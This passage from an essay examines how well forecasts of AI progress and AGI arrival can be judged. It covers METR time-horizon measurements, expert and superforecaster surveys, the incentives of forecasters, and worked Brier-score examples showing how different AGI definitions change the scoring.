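It will also be hard to tell whether the forecast with the earliest date comes true. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The fit depends on tasks that a system sometimes fails, so when a system succeeds at nearly all of them, one or two results can change the estimate a lot. This is why Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is given only as "at least 16 hours". Mustafa Suleyman, who signed DeepMind's cautious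 essay in 2015 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted in 2025 that systems would act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. METR's current tasks couldn't confirm even a much weaker version of this prediction.

Julian Schrittwieser, who had worked on MuZero at DeepMind, predicted that AI models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Models reached that mark months early on METR's 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. He was wrong by the stricter 80% horizon, on which the best system METR had measured by May managed barely three hours.

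Experts have been slow to adjust to this trend as well. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for Mythos Preview that already covered more than four fifths of the increase experts expected by December. Experts gave an even chance of reaching an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028.

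Even an AI that could reliably complete METR's month-long tasks wouldn't be human-level AI. Those tasks are mostly programming problems with clear criteria for success, while a month in a job also involves unclear instructions, other people's mistakes and learning from earlier work. The trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down is old for this field, but it showed that people can badly misjudge how much such tools help with real work.

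### From near forecasts to distant dates

If experts keep underestimating how well AI will do on tests, their dates for human-level AI may also be too late, since the improvements that raise test scores should also bring human-level AI closer. This assumes that the remaining work resembles the work that tests measure. Experts could be wrong about benchmarks and still be right that it will take decades to turn high scores into a machine that can do every job. Some questions in the 2022 tournament, such as one on the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, will provide some evidence on this when they resolve in 2030.

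Armstrong and Sotala distinguish two kinds of progress. "Grind" comes from steady effort and money, and people can forecast it reasonably well. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates. "Insight" depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem. METR's trend is useful for dating human-level AI if grind is enough. But Legg lists the ability to keep learning on the job among the remaining gaps, and if closing that gap takes a new idea, the trend can't be used to predict when someone will have it.

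In the 2022 tournament, the institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved short-range questions with their long-term estimates of threats to humanity, including AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future as much as inaccurate ones did, so knowing who was accurate doesn't help to choose between their views. These were forecasts of catastrophe, but there is no comparable evidence that accurate forecasters favour one date for human-level AI over another.

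A correct "not yet" is particularly weak evidence. Suppose that since 2018 a sceptic has given human-level AI a 1% chance each year and an optimist has given it 10%. The sceptic's view implies an even chance of arrival within about 69 years, and the optimist's within about seven. After eight years without human-level AI, the sceptic has been more nearly right every time:

$$\frac{0.99^8}{0.90^8} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.43} \approx 2.1$$

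What happened over the eight years was only about twice as likely on the sceptic's view as on the optimist's, so someone who initially thought the optimist three times as likely to be right should still lean towards the optimist. Both Brier scores for the period look excellent, at 0.0001 for the sceptic and 0.01 for the optimist.

### Forecasters with a stake

People who work on human-level AI expect it sooner than others do. AI Impacts (2015) found that AGI researchers gave dates about five to at least 60 years earlier than other AI researchers, depending on which part of the distribution one compares. Armstrong's recount also suggests this. Wishful thinking could explain the gap, as could optimists' tendency to choose the field, which may affect the surveys too. AGI researchers may also know more about the subject.

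People who choose to make a public statement also differ from those who answer a survey. In a rough comparison of similar groups, AI Impacts found that dates from surveys were about a decade later than dates from public statements. Averaging dates from interviews and social media will therefore give an earlier result than a survey would, even if everyone quoted is sincere.

Company heads have a more direct interest, because an early date can attract investors and staff. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language for its effect on the public. Such forecasts may also help bring about what they predict if they draw hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling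 prophecy", because companies planned around it for fear of falling behind.

Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and choosing forecasters with no stake doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had less to gain from fast AI progress than the AI experts did, yet they were less accurate on all four AI questions. A forecaster's interests are a reason to check their argument and track record more carefully, but they don't show whether the predicted date is too early or too late, or by how much.

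### Has AGI already arrived?

By the autumn of 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had said that AGI existed, as had some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll. Legg disagreed. Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026), and ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI despite its near-perfect score on unfamiliar games.

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because current systems are so uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. If the definition requires every task, a single persistent weakness disqualifies a system. If it requires most economically valuable work, people can still disagree about what "most" covers.

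Two predictions from jessicata's list show what this does to a score. In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose expected one or more AI companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created AGI. David Patterson said there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, and he defined it as AI capable of doing all jobs. Someone who gave a 90% chance to "AGI by the end of 2026" would get opposite results from the two standards:

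| Standard | Verdict in late 2026 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders say that AGI exists | True | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| AI can do all jobs | False | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Roose also made a broader claim, that people are losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence, and a company's announcement can't settle that.

Forecasts about a single profession can also be judged by the wrong measure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair verdict on his advice, but employment figures don't show whether a program could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021, as he predicted.

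Organisers of forecasts have tried to avoid such arguments by naming a judge. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Their squared errors will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both below 0.01 if he doesn't. A majority of the institute's panel will decide its newer question, for which the median expert gave 2050. That question's definition lets a system fall short on up to a tenth of the useful tasks in each occupation and cost up to five times as much as a person. Bostrom might be satisfied years before most of the panel is, or long after, so the two questions could have different answers for the same machine.
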